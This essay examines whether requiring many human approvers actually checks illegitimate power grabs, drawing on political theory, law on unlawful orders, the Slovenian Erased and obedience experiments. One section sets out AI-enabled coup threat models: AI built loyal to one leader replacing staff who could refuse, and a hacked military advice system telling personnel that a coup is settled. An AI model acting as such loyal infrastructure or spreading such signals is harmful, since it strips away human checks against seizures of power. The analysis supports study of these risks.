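# Officials' Obedience to Lawful-Seeming Orders and the Limits of Requiring Human Cooperation

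## Why power grabs have needed many people, and why legal appearance matters

Power-seekers, meaning individuals or small groups trying to gain or keep political power illegitimately, have usually needed help from many people. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to guard buildings, officials to draft and publish decrees, police to make arrests and clerks to pay salaries. Any of these people could refuse. The cooperation check is the limit that this dependence places on a power-seeker.

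The idea is centuries old, and researchers who worry that AI could do the work of those soldiers and clerks have recently used it to propose rules that would keep some people necessary. These rules create human approvers, people whose consent a system or procedure requires before an action goes ahead. How much the approvers protect against a power grab depends heavily on how they treat lawful-seeming orders, which are instructions that the recipient has ordinary reasons to think are legal, whether or not they are. Such an order comes from the right office, cites a statute and perhaps has a lawyer's memo attached. If officials carry out most of these orders, a procedure that requires many approvers can still stop very little.

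### Rulers and the people they depend on

An early and famous statement of the cooperation check is Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (written around 1548; translated into English by Harry Kurz in 1942). La Boétie asked why a million people would serve one man who has "no other power than the power they give him". The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he needs some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. La Boétie argued that if people stopped helping the tyrant, he would fall without anyone attacking him, like a statue that has lost its pedestal.

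Later in the essay, La Boétie explained why people keep helping a tyrant. He thought a chain of office-holders does more to keep a tyrant in power than armed guards do, since Roman emperors were killed by their own archers more often than they were saved by them. Five or six people have direct access to the ruler, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more hold provinces or manage finances under the six hundred. He thought the chain might eventually tie millions of people to the tyrant. Those in it gain money, rank and protection from punishment for what they have done, so the people whose refusal would hurt the ruler most have strong reasons not to refuse.

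Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, started from the same puzzle and gave more weight to belief. He reasoned that the governed always have more force than their governors, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his soldiers, the mamluks, by what they believed. Hume thought that fear also depended on belief, because one man's own strength reaches only a little way, and people beyond its reach fear him only because they expect others to obey him.

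Hume divided the relevant beliefs into opinion of interest and opinion of right. Opinion of interest is the sense that the existing government is about as advantageous as any other that people could easily set up. Opinion of right includes the belief that certain people are entitled to rule. Hume observed that nations become attached to their old governments and even to the old names of offices, which helps to explain why legal appearance matters so much. A power-seeker who keeps the familiar titles and procedures can draw on officials' loyalty to the constitution. Hume also noticed that it helps to begin with some lawful authority, because a group with even a small constitutional share of power can stretch it gradually, as he thought the House of Commons had done in England. A group with no share has no pretext for taking any. By that reasoning, an incumbent president is better placed to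 seize power than a rebellious colonel.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned these observations into a theory of how to bring down governments without violence. Mikayla Novak traces part of Sharp's work to La Boétie. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), Sharp listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority (or legitimacy), human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions. Each depends on cooperation, even sanctions, because somebody has to carry out the punishment. When people stop believing the ruler has a right to command, they begin to withhold help, and the other sources start to weaken. Bureaucrats may decline to carry out instructions, and soldiers and police may grow lax or mutiny.

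Sharp attached demanding conditions to this. Refusal has to be widespread and continue despite punishment. It also has to be organized, since a ruler can deal with isolated objectors one at a time. Part of the population often stays loyal, which gives the ruler police and soldiers to use against the rest. Sharp was describing what a population can achieve if it meets these conditions, not predicting that it will.

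A common objection to the consent theory of power is that withdrawing consent works against squeamish rulers but fails against ruthless ones, who can kill whoever refuses. *Power in Nonviolence Theory*, in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, replies that a ruler also needs the consent of functionaries. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the theory depend mostly on people inside the state, and the social scientist Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), found its account of them thin. Sharp divided society into rulers and subjects, but in a bureaucracy nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, and the hierarchy, division of labor and regular procedures draw people into patterns of behavior that are hard to escape. Martin added that the theory works best when there is an obvious oppressor, and he noted how often Sharp used Stalinism and Nazism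 as examples. An official who receives an order in the proper form may not see an oppressor.

### What changes when AI can do the work

All these writers took for granted that a ruler needs people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what happens if that stops being true. It concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offense, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. A leader could have such systems built to be loyal to one person. Human staff can refuse an order, report it to outsiders, or use discretion in how they carry it out. A leader who replaced them with loyal AI would remove all three possibilities.

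Partial replacement could be enough. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. It argues that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A partly automated army could get around both obstacles. After a coup, the new ruler could replace the human supporters who had made it possible, leaving people like La Boétie's six thousand office-holders with no bargaining power.

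*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, makes a similar case, noting that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone organizing work on that scale has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its forecast is uncertain. For example, competition might put equally capable AI in many hands, and power might stay spread out by default.

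Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long statement of their intended values, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It says that people trying to grab or entrench power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. It calls this need a "natural check" that advanced AI could remove, and asks Claude to count itself among the "many hands" that such power grabs have required and to refuse to help.

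They write that the check works when enough people refuse to go along with "clearly illegitimate actions". A later Forethought article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, similarly credits officials and soldiers with refusing or slowing down orders that are "clearly unlawful or undemocratic". Such clear cases are the most favorable for the check. Neither description covers officials who cannot tell whether an order is legitimate, or who have been given good reasons to think it is.

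Askell and colleagues say that in unclear cases Claude should ask whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether that power remains subject to elections, courts and a free press, and whether the action is open or depends on concealment. They also warn that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change in ways that make them more likely, and they do not want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on what the law requires. The questions are sensible for someone who can see the whole plan, but a budget officer with one transfer order to sign sees only a small part of it. A well-prepared legal justification is also designed to make the process look fair.

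### The argument against counting people

The case for doubting the cooperation check has five premises.

1. A requirement for human participation protects only if enough of the participants refuse.
2. Officials mainly refuse what they recognize as unlawful.
3. A power-seeker can often make an order look lawful.
4. A power-seeker can replace many of the officials who still refuse.
5. Some officials help without waiting for an order.

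The conclusion is that counting the people whom an action requires overstates the protection they give.

Premise 1 only restates how the check works, although what counts as "enough" varies widely. One refusal can stop a procedure that needs every signature, but an army can lose a third of its officers and still take a capital. The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3 together. Legal cover would gain a power-seeker little if officials refused harmful orders whatever the law said, and officials' reliance on it would matter much less if convincing cover were hard to obtain. Both premises are claims about how people and institutions behave, so experiments, surveys and history can count against them. Premises 4 and 5 weaken the check further, but the conclusion could hold without them.

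Needing many people slows a power grab and makes it harder to hide, even when nobody refuses. This is the best reason not to push the argument about obedience too far. Forethought notes that building up an armed force takes many people a long time, which makes secrecy nearly impossible. Governments also underuse some of their legal powers because they lack staff. Officials who obey every instruction still take time, leave records and may talk to journalists. The argument is against a narrower assumption, that each additional person whose consent a plan needs adds a substantial chance of refusal.

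### Ten approvers and one legal opinion

Some arithmetic shows how that assumption fails. Forethought suggests that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons might need approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. It also suggests that AI systems might help with certain sensitive research only after several people approve. Suppose such a procedure has ten human approvers, all of whom must consent, and that each has a 30% chance of refusing a particular illegitimate order.

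The order goes through only if all ten consent. If they judge independently and each has a 70% chance of consenting, the chance that all ten do is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The chance that at least one refuses is therefore about 97%, even though each person has only a 30% chance of refusing.

Now suppose that none of the ten approvers examines the order closely. They all rely on the same legal opinion, and either they all see through it or none of them does. Each approver still has a 30% chance of refusing, but the chance that at least one refuses is now also 30%, the same as if there were only one approver. This is correlated refusal, the tendency of approvers to refuse or comply together because they rely on the same information or signal.

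Real panels would fall in between. If the ten relied on the shared opinion half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 64%. A good legal disguise can also make each approver less likely to refuse, which is a separate problem from correlation. The table shows both effects, using 5% as an illustrative chance that each approver refuses a well-disguised order.

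| Approvers | Chance that each refuses | At least one refuses, judging independently | At least one refuses, sharing one opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 97% | 30% |
| 20 | 30% | 99.9% | 30% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 5% |

Doubling the number of approvers helps a fair amount if they judge independently, but not at all if they share an opinion. The figures also assume that a single refusal is final, so they are all too high if the power-seeker can replace whoever refuses and try again.

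An AI system can provide a shared signal, just as a legal memo can. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI system for strategic advice because it is better than its rivals. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already settled. Thousands of people could in principle refuse, but they all rely on the same system for advice, and no serious opposition comes from within the military.

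Correlation can also work against the power-seeker. Suppose a coup needs any five of ten battalions, each with a 30% chance of refusing. The plotters fail only if six or more refuse, which happens about 5% of the time if the battalions decide independently and 30% of the time if they all decide together. This illustrates Sharp's point about organization. When it takes many refusals to stop something, scattered ones achieve little, and people need a common signal that the order is illegitimate. When a single refusal is enough, a common signal weakens the safeguard, especially if the power-seeker supplies it.

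## How the law tells officials which orders to refuse

The law could help isolated officials coordinate their refusals by stating in advance which orders nobody should carry out. Most legal systems have such rules, but legislators and judges wrote many of them to decide whom to punish after an atrocity, or to keep offices running when a subordinate disagrees with a superior. The rules require refusal in only a narrow set of cases.

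### Two duties that can collide

Every public servant has a duty to obey the law and a duty to obey superiors. Usually the same act satisfies both. In *The obedience dilemma*, Žgur (2026) traces the first duty to the principle of legality, under which official decisions must rest on valid law, and the second to the need for an efficient hierarchy. When a superior orders something that the law forbids, the official has to break one of them. Žgur calls the provisions that settle which duty comes first "rules of conflict."

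In Slovenia, a civil servant who thinks a spoken order would require unlawful conduct can ask for it in writing. If the written order still requires unlawful conduct, the official may refuse it, and must do so if carrying it out would be a crime. Italian officials have less freedom to refuse. An official who considers an order manifestly unlawful must object and give reasons, but has to comply if the superior repeats the order in writing, unless the act would be a criminal or administrative offence.

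Žgur concludes that such rules generally put obedience first, even for unlawful orders, until the order approaches the criminal law. This limit matters because many steps in a power grab are not crimes for the person who takes them. A clerk who transfers a prosecutor, moves money between budgets or changes an entry in a register may help break constitutional law without committing any offence.

German officials start from a more demanding position. As the German parliament's research service explains in *Aspekte zu Dienstpflichten von Beamten* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021), they bear full personal responsibility for the legality of their official acts. They must check their superiors' instructions against the law, as far as their post, training and experience allow. Remonstration, an official's formal objection to an order, is the way to pass that responsibility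 upward. For federal officials it works like this:

1. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must raise the doubt with the immediate superior without delay.
2. If the superior upholds the order and the doubt remains, the official must take it to the next superior up.
3. If that person confirms the order, the official must carry it out, and can ask for the confirmation in writing.
4. The official is then free of personal responsibility for the order's legality, and the superior who confirmed it has to answer for the decision.
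5. The official must still refuse, and stays responsible, if the act would violate human dignity, or if it would be a criminal or regulatory offence and the official could recognize it as one.

If waiting would be dangerous and the official cannot reach the higher superior in time, the immediate superior's demand has the same effect as a confirmation.

Remonstration forces two people to consider the objection, and a superior who knows that an order is illegal may not want to sign it. It also takes time and leaves a record. But it works much less well if the superiors are part of the scheme or sincerely trust the ministry's lawyers. Once they confirm the order, the official who was worried enough to object has a duty to comply and little to fear from doing so, and the procedure may even have made refusal less likely.

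### The presumption that military orders are lawful

Soldiers face the same conflict, with higher stakes. *(Un)lawful Orders* (Ghiotto, 2025) explains how US military law handles it. Courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not cover a "patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime". A court-martial sentenced one service member to thirty days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge for refusing an order to take the anthrax vaccine. The service member argued that the order was unlawful, but the appeal failed.

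A separate rule protects some people who obey unlawful orders. In March 1968, Lieutenant William Calley's platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and at his trial Calley said that he had followed orders. The military judge told the jury that obeying an unlawful order is an excuse unless the accused knew it was unlawful, or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The jury convicted Calley of murdering 22 people. Some of Calley's men had recognized at once that the killing was wrong. One refused to join the shooting, and another refused to hand over his weapon.

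Together, these rules encourage an unsure officer to obey. Suppose a captain thinks there is a 70% chance that an order is unlawful, but can see that lawyers could argue either side. If the captain obeys and a court later finds the order unlawful, the defense should apply, because the illegality was not plain. If the captain refuses, there is a 30% chance that the order was lawful and the refusal a crime. The maximum penalty for willfully disobeying a superior officer is five years' confinement, or death in time of war. Even a captain who is 90% sure that the order is unlawful takes the greater legal risk by refusing.

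Real cases are less clear, because the captain cannot know where a court will draw the line. Ghiotto notes that civilian courts may be less willing to accept the defense. There is also little precedent. Ghiotto found 42 citations of the Calley appeal since 1973, but none in which a court had relied on it to decide whether an order was manifestly illegal. The legal scholar Mark Osiel, whom Ghiotto cites, does not count an order as manifestly illegal if a person could discover its illegality "only by a trip to the library".

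Ghiotto's main example is a president who loses an election and orders a Navy special forces team to kill the winner. The president invokes the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops at home, and attaches a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Ghiotto argues that this "gloss of lawfulness" could leave officers unsure whether the order is manifestly illegal. The example is probably too extreme for the argument, since killing an unarmed politician is close to what Calley's men recognized as murder. An order to detain protest leaders or take custody of ballot boxes would support the argument better, because its legality may depend on facts the officer cannot check.

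### Black flags and international crimes

Israel's test comes from another massacre, in 1956, when Israeli soldiers killed 49 residents of the Arab village of Kafr Qasim as they came home from their fields. Al-Monitor (2016) reports that the army had declared a curfew half an hour earlier and that the villagers did not know about it. Judge Benjamin Halevy ruled that the order to shoot them was manifestly unlawful. In the translation quoted in *Missing in Action* (Bassok, 2016), he wrote that the mark of such an order "should fly like a black flag above the order given", and that its unlawfulness is of a kind "piercing the eye and revolting the heart". He excluded, among other things, unlawfulness "discernible only to the eyes of legal experts", so the best-known statement of the duty to disobey explicitly leaves out well-disguised orders.

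Bassok argues that courts have treated two different tests as one. The first asks whether a reasonable person would conclude that the order is clearly illegal, and the second asks whether the order is morally repulsive. An officer who tells a driver to exceed the speed limit by 10 mph to be on time for a routine activity gives an order that is clearly illegal but hardly repulsive. An order can also be repulsive without being clearly illegal, as when lawyers have approved something that a soldier finds repugnant.

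International law began with a stricter rule, which made no exception for orders that looked legal. After the trial of the Nazi leaders, the UN's International Law Commission set out the principles behind the judgment. Cassese's *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* records Nuremberg Principle IV, under which the fact that a person acted on a superior's order "does not relieve him from responsibility under international law", provided that "a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

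Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, partly restored the excuse. A person who commits a war crime under orders can escape responsibility if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and "the order was not manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

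Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* describes Article 33 as a compromise between delegations that wanted no defense of superior orders and others, chiefly the United States, that wanted to protect their soldiers. It also criticizes the court's first ruling on the article, in the Al Hassan case, where the judges said the defense covers people who commit a crime but not people who only assist with one. An officer who arranges supplies from a distant command center may be less able to see the crime than the soldiers on the spot, yet under this reading only the soldiers could use the defense.

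Both international rules apply only to crimes under international law. Canceling an election or occupying a parliament is not in itself one of those crimes, so an official ordered to do either usually has to rely on domestic rules.

### Where disguised orders fall

Whether an order is lawful and whether it seems lawful are separate questions, and together they give four kinds of order.

| | Seems lawful to the recipient | Seems unlawful to the recipient |
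|---|---|---|
| Lawful | A ministry tells a local office to do a task that a statute assigns to it | A commander orders a service member to take the anthrax vaccine |
| Unlawful | An Israeli officer sends a resident to a suspect's door, under a procedure that military lawyers approved | A commander tells soldiers at Kafr Qasim to shoot villagers on their way home |

The manifest-illegality tests require refusal only for the flagrant cases in the bottom right cell. A power-seeker with good lawyers will try to move an unlawful order to the left by making it look lawful. Officials may still be allowed to refuse a disguised order, since in US law only lawful orders are binding. But they have to trust their own judgment over their superiors' and accept the consequences if a court disagrees.

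Under the Early Warning Procedure, Israeli soldiers who believed a dangerous terrorist was in a house asked a Palestinian neighbor to approach it and tell the people inside to come out. Israeli forces used the procedure hundreds of times between 2002 and 2005. Military lawyers and the Attorney General had both approved it before the Supreme Court ruled it illegal, so until then a soldier who asked whether the order was lawful would have been told that it was. Bassok thinks a soldier's revulsion at endangering a bystander could have been a better guide than the legal advice, and worries that soldiers stop consulting their consciences once they learn that lawyers decide what is legal.

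An argument between two former Israeli officials gives some support to this worry. In May 2023 an airstrike in Gaza killed three senior members of the armed group Islamic Jihad and ten civilians. Eli Bachar, once the chief legal adviser to Israel's domestic security service, wrote that black flags marked the order. Ran Goren, a former deputy commander of the air force, replied that pilots need not examine every mission for a black flag, because they can rely on a chain of command that includes legal review. Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* (2023) treats Goren's reply as evidence that legal clearance can relieve pilots of having to ask whether an order is manifestly unlawful. The exchange also shows that "manifest" is an unreliable standard, since two experienced insiders disagreed about whether the same order was obviously illegal.

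Brigaglia (2026), in *Obedience and control*, accepts that manifest criminality may be a reasonable test for deciding whom to punish, but considers it too low a standard for running an administration properly. Ideally, officials would carry out normal orders almost automatically, but would learn to notice suspicious ones and stop to examine them. Brigaglia leaves open how far training can teach that skill.

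Legislators have reasons not to go much further. If officials could refuse orders whenever they read a statute differently from their superiors, they could block a legitimate government's program or refuse a lawful order to defend a parliament against a coup.

### The Slovenian "Erased"

In the hardest case for these rules, civil servants did serious harm by updating a register. Slovenia declared independence from Yugoslavia on June 25, 1991. About 200,000 of its residents, roughly a tenth of the population, were not Slovenian, and those from other Yugoslav republics had six months to apply for citizenship on favorable terms. More than 174,000 people applied and more than 170,000 succeeded. The new Aliens Act became "applicable" to the rest two months after the deadline, but it did not specify what would happen to their existing permanent residence.

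The Interior Ministry decided that question in an unpublished circular dated February 27, 1992. It told local offices that these people's status had to be "resolved" and the registers "cleaned up", and that their identity documents were no longer valid, even those Slovenian authorities had issued. Local officials removed more than 25,000 people from the register of permanent residents. Those people, now known as the Erased, lost their right to live in the country and with it their work permits, pensions and health care. Many became stateless, and some faced detention or deportation.

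For seven years the courts, including the Supreme Court, upheld what the ministry had done. In February 1999 the Constitutional Court found the Aliens Act unconstitutional because it set no conditions for these people to obtain permanent residence. In a second ruling, on April 3, 2003, the court faulted the law that parliament had passed to repair the damage, because it did not recognize their residence from the date of the erasure. The European Court of Human Rights gave the final judgment in *Kurić and Others v. Slovenia* on June 26, 2012, twenty years after the circular. It found discrimination and violations of the rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy, and ordered Slovenia to pay compensation.

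Žgur knows of no local official who refused or objected, though some may have protested internally. He attributes this to disciplinary power, an idea he takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault. Bureaucracies train staff to respond to an instruction's source and to carry it out without reconsidering its content. The ministry had held sessions to teach local staff the new procedures, and it sent the order as a circular, the form much of their routine guidance took. Each official handled a small part of the process. Superiors also control promotions and transfers. Žgur quotes an Italian police officer who said that immigration law can be read in many ways and that officers choose the ministry's reading because their careers depend on it. Žgur expects the habit of obedience to be even stronger in armies, which train for it more intensely.

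This is plausible, but the case cannot establish it. Žgur assumes that the officials could and should have known the order was unlawful, and does not report what any of them thought at the time. The same facts fit a simpler explanation, that the officials had little way of knowing that the order was unlawful. The statute was vague, the ministry responsible for applying it had given its interpretation, and the country's highest ordinary court later agreed with the ministry. An official who studied the question for a week might reasonably have concluded that the circular was lawful. If that explains the lack of refusals, training officials to be braver would have changed nothing.

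Slovenia's current rule on unlawful orders might not have helped much either. It requires officials to refuse an order only when it involves a crime, and removing an entry from a register on a ministry's instructions is not obviously a crime. An official who realized the circular was unlawful would have been allowed to refuse, but probably not required to. A government that wanted to remove its opponents from an electoral roll could send the same kind of circular.

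### The American dispute over refusing orders

These questions became a public dispute in the United States in November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious behavior. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and moved to reduce his retirement rank. A federal judge blocked that step the following month.

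The lawmakers were right that service members need only obey lawful orders, but the duty to refuse unlawful ones is weaker in law than their video suggested. As the legal publication Lawfare points out, the military code has no separate criminal penalty for failing to refuse an unlawful order, although the professional norm is strong. A soldier who carries out such an order risks prosecution for the act itself, such as murder. The code also does not define an unlawful order, and the video did not identify any order that troops should refuse.

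Survey evidence suggests that most service members know they must disobey illegal orders. In June 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, polled more than 800 active-duty troops. About four in five understood this duty, and roughly one in ten said they would obey any order. Asked for examples of orders to refuse, respondents most often named harming civilians.

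That is encouraging for a case like My Lai, but much less relevant to a domestic deployment whose legality depends on whether an insurrection exists. Under the Insurrection Act the president makes that finding, and Ghiotto cites an 1874 Supreme Court decision that treated a similar presidential finding as one courts could not review. A lieutenant who receives the order is in a worse position than a judge to question that finding.

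## What obedience experiments measured

The law sets out which orders officials should refuse, but how many would refuse is a question about behavior. Since the 1960s psychologists have studied a version of this question by having an authority tell ordinary people to hurt someone and counting how many continued. The researchers varied who gave the instruction, who suffered and who else was in the room, and obedience rose and fell a great deal as a result. That makes the experiments relevant to officials, although they did not test whether people can recognize an illegal order.

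### Milgram's procedure

Stanley Milgram ran his experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. *The Obedience Experiments* (Gibson, 2019) describes the procedure. A volunteer arrived for what he thought was a study of punishment and learning, and met an actor who worked for Milgram and posed as another volunteer. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped electrodes to the learner in the next room, then sat the teacher at a machine with levers marked from 15 to 450 volts. The only real shock the machine gave was one of 45 volts, to the teacher.

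The teacher tested the learner's memory of word pairs and gave a shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time. In the best-known version, the learner yelped at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, refused to answer after 300 and fell silent from 345. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four prompts in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended when the teacher still refused after the fourth prompt or had given the 450-volt shock three times.

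In Milgram's first published version, where the learner only pounded on the wall, 26 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. The result was almost the same when the learner shouted protests (25 of 40) or said he had a heart condition (26 of 40). *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) notes that the rate was about 500 times what psychiatrists had predicted from a description of the study.

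The finding has held up fairly well. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, describe a partial repeat by the psychologist Jerry Burger in 2009, which stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In Burger's version, 70% of participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% (33 of 40) in Milgram's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of Milgram's 33, 26 continued to the end, so most people who ignored the learner's first demand for release ignored the later ones too.

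### When obedience rose and fell

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. The table gives the ones that come closest to an official's situation.

| Version | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person gives the shocks while the participant does a supporting task | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Standard version | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The experimenter leaves and puts a fellow participant in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
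| An office building in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| The experimenter gives instructions by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| The experimenter leaves and a fellow participant, with no authority, suggests the shocks | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0 of 20, or 4 of 20 on another count |
| The participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

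Most of these groups are small, so the individual percentages are rough. To address this, Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions with 740 participants, of whom 323 (43.6%) went to the end. They left out two versions in which continuing meant disobeying the experimenter. They then coded each version for 14 features and used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each was linked to obedience with the others held constant.

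Obedience varied with eight features of the experiments. Participants obeyed less when the experimenter gave no direct instruction, when two experimenters disagreed, when peers refused and when the experimenter was out of the room. They also obeyed less when the learner was physically close or was a friend or relative, and more when somebody else gave the shock. Oddly, they obeyed slightly more when the authority was merely another participant, but the researchers suspect that this result is unreliable.

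In the pooled analysis, the prestige of the setting made no reliable difference to obedience, although textbooks often use the Bridgeport version to show that it does. In that version, Milgram moved the study from Yale to a dingy office in an industrial town, and 19 people obeyed instead of 26. The pooled result suggests that an official might comply with an order from an obscure local agency nearly as readily as with one from a famous ministry.

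In two versions, an actor posing as a fellow participant called for higher shocks. When the experimenter left without giving anyone authority and the actor merely suggested the increases, only 4 of 20 participants went to the end. When the experimenter first gave the actor authority to choose the shocks, 11 of 20 did. Haslam and colleagues think the low figure came from the lack of a clear instruction, not from the actor's lack of rank. If so, an aide with no formal office could get considerable compliance by showing a written delegation from someone who has one.

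Disagreement among authorities had one of the largest effects on obedience. Milgram counted no obedient participants when one experimenter said to stop and the other said to continue. Haslam and colleagues counted 4 of 20 because they used a later part of the session in which participants could go to 450 volts. Both counts are far below the 65% obedience rate in the standard experiment. A power-seeker with one favorable and one unfavorable legal opinion therefore has good reason to make sure staff see only the favorable one.

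Refusal by peers was about as powerful when two peers refused, but not when only one did. In Milgram's version, two actors playing fellow teachers walked away from the task, and 36 of the 40 participants eventually stopped too. Burger had participants watch one person refuse, and they obeyed as often as those who had seen nobody refuse. The two studies differ in other ways, but a lone objector may look eccentric. Sharp's point that scattered refusals achieve little may therefore apply even inside a small office.

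### The Utrecht studies

Few officials ever have to hurt someone physically. In the 1980s, the Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers designed an experiment at Utrecht University around the kind of harm officials do through administrative work. The victim was a job applicant, played by an actor, who had to pass a test at the laboratory to get the job (Meeus and Raaijmakers, 1986, *Administrative Obedience*).

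The researchers told participants to make a series of negative remarks to the applicant while he worked, to make him nervous as part of a research project. He grew increasingly agitated, and if a participant made all the remarks, the applicant failed the test and stayed unemployed. The experimenter was present and had prompts like Milgram's for participants who hesitated.

More than 90% of participants in the 1986 study carried out the instructions, even though they thought the instructions were unfair and disliked the task. Gibson gives 83% and 91% for the two standard versions in the wider research program. These rates are well above Milgram's 65%. Meeus and Raaijmakers had expected this because their participants did not have to use violence.

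The other results looked much like Milgram's. Obedience fell when the experimenter left the room, and it dropped to 16% when two peers refused. Telling people beforehand what the experiment would involve did not reduce obedience.

Obedience did fall when the researchers told participants they were legally responsible for their actions. This is the closest either research program came to studying legal cover. A lawful-seeming order has the opposite effect on a worried official, who can point to a superior or a lawyer if anything goes wrong. Judging by the Utrecht evidence, a superior's confirmation under the German remonstration procedure would probably make people more willing to carry out the order.

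The liability result may reflect fear more than conscience. Participants had learned of a risk to themselves, not of any new harm to the applicant. If fear explains the result, a power-seeker could undo it by promising pardons. The threat of punishment can also discourage refusal, as it does under military law.

These studies also complicate the premise that officials mainly refuse what they recognize as unlawful. The Utrecht participants could tell for themselves that the instructions were unfair, yet nearly all of them complied. However, "unfair" is a weaker judgment than "illegal", and an official who is sure that an order breaks the law might behave differently.

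### Handing responsibility to the authority

In his 1974 book, Milgram explained his results with what he called the agentic state. He thought that people who enter a hierarchy come to see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes, and no longer feel responsible for what they do. If Milgram was right, officials would carry out a lawful-seeming order almost regardless of its content, because its form and source mark it as another person's decision. They would refuse mainly when the chain of command broke down or when something made them feel responsible again.

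Some later work supports part of this. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard's team had people decide whether to shock someone, either freely or under orders. Scientific American reports that those under orders said they felt less responsible, and that their brains responded less strongly to a tone played while they chose. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action and results* (2024), Akyüz, Marien and colleagues studied people in online meetings. They built on an earlier finding that people who act under coercion perceive a longer gap between their action and its result. Some researchers take this longer gap as a sign of a weaker sense of control.

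The University of Regensburg (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people to destroy live bugs in a coffee grinder, though the bugs were not actually killed. More people went ahead when the researchers demanded it than when they kept reminding participants that the decision was theirs. Participants found the task distressing either way, so those who obeyed were not indifferent to what they thought they were doing.

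Milgram's own data fit his theory less well. He asked participants to divide responsibility for the shocks among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. As Gibson explains, those who had obeyed gave themselves almost as large a share as they gave the experimenter. When two other psychologists repeated the experiment, how people divided responsibility did not predict whether they had obeyed. In Utrecht, participants put the most responsibility on the experimenter in the version where peers rebelled and only 16% obeyed, so people can evidently hold the authority responsible and still refuse.

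Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend Milgram in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They point out that participants divided up the responsibility afterward, when they had had time to blame themselves, and may have felt quite different at the machine. They also ran an experiment with 80 people in Poland, half of whom spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him, while the rest only tested him. If people obey because they do not feel responsible, those who had taught the learner should have obeyed less.

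The evidence for that was weak. The experiment ended at 150 volts, which 36 of the 40 testers and 31 of the 40 teachers reached. The difference was not statistically significant, and by one of the researchers' own calculations, the result was about seven times more likely if teaching had no effect. The teachers did need more prompting than the testers. An official who has met the people affected by an order might likewise hesitate longer but still sign it.

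Grzyb and Dolinski also discuss a simpler explanation, from Russell and Künstler, that many people kept going because they dreaded confronting the experimenter. On average, about 11% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without a direct confrontation, compared with about 55% where they could not. Milgram's versions often differed in several ways at once, so this comparison does not establish that dread of confrontation caused the difference. But if this explanation is right, officials would find it much easier to quietly leave a dubious order undone than to refuse it in front of the minister.

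### Sharing the authority's goal

A newer theory, engaged followership, holds that people carry out harmful instructions because they identify with the authority's goal. In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), Reicher, S. A. Haslam and Smith argue that Milgram's participants were active followers who believed in science, and that their obedience depended on whether they identified more with the experimenter or with the learner.

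On this theory, an official who believed in the president's program would carry out the order and perhaps look for ways to do more. A colleague who cared more about the constitution, or about the people the order would hurt, might resist even if the order's legal form was perfect. The legal form would still help secure obedience from officials who are loyal to the law itself, since it lets them believe that obeying upholds the law. A power-seeker would gain most from choosing staff who share the cause.

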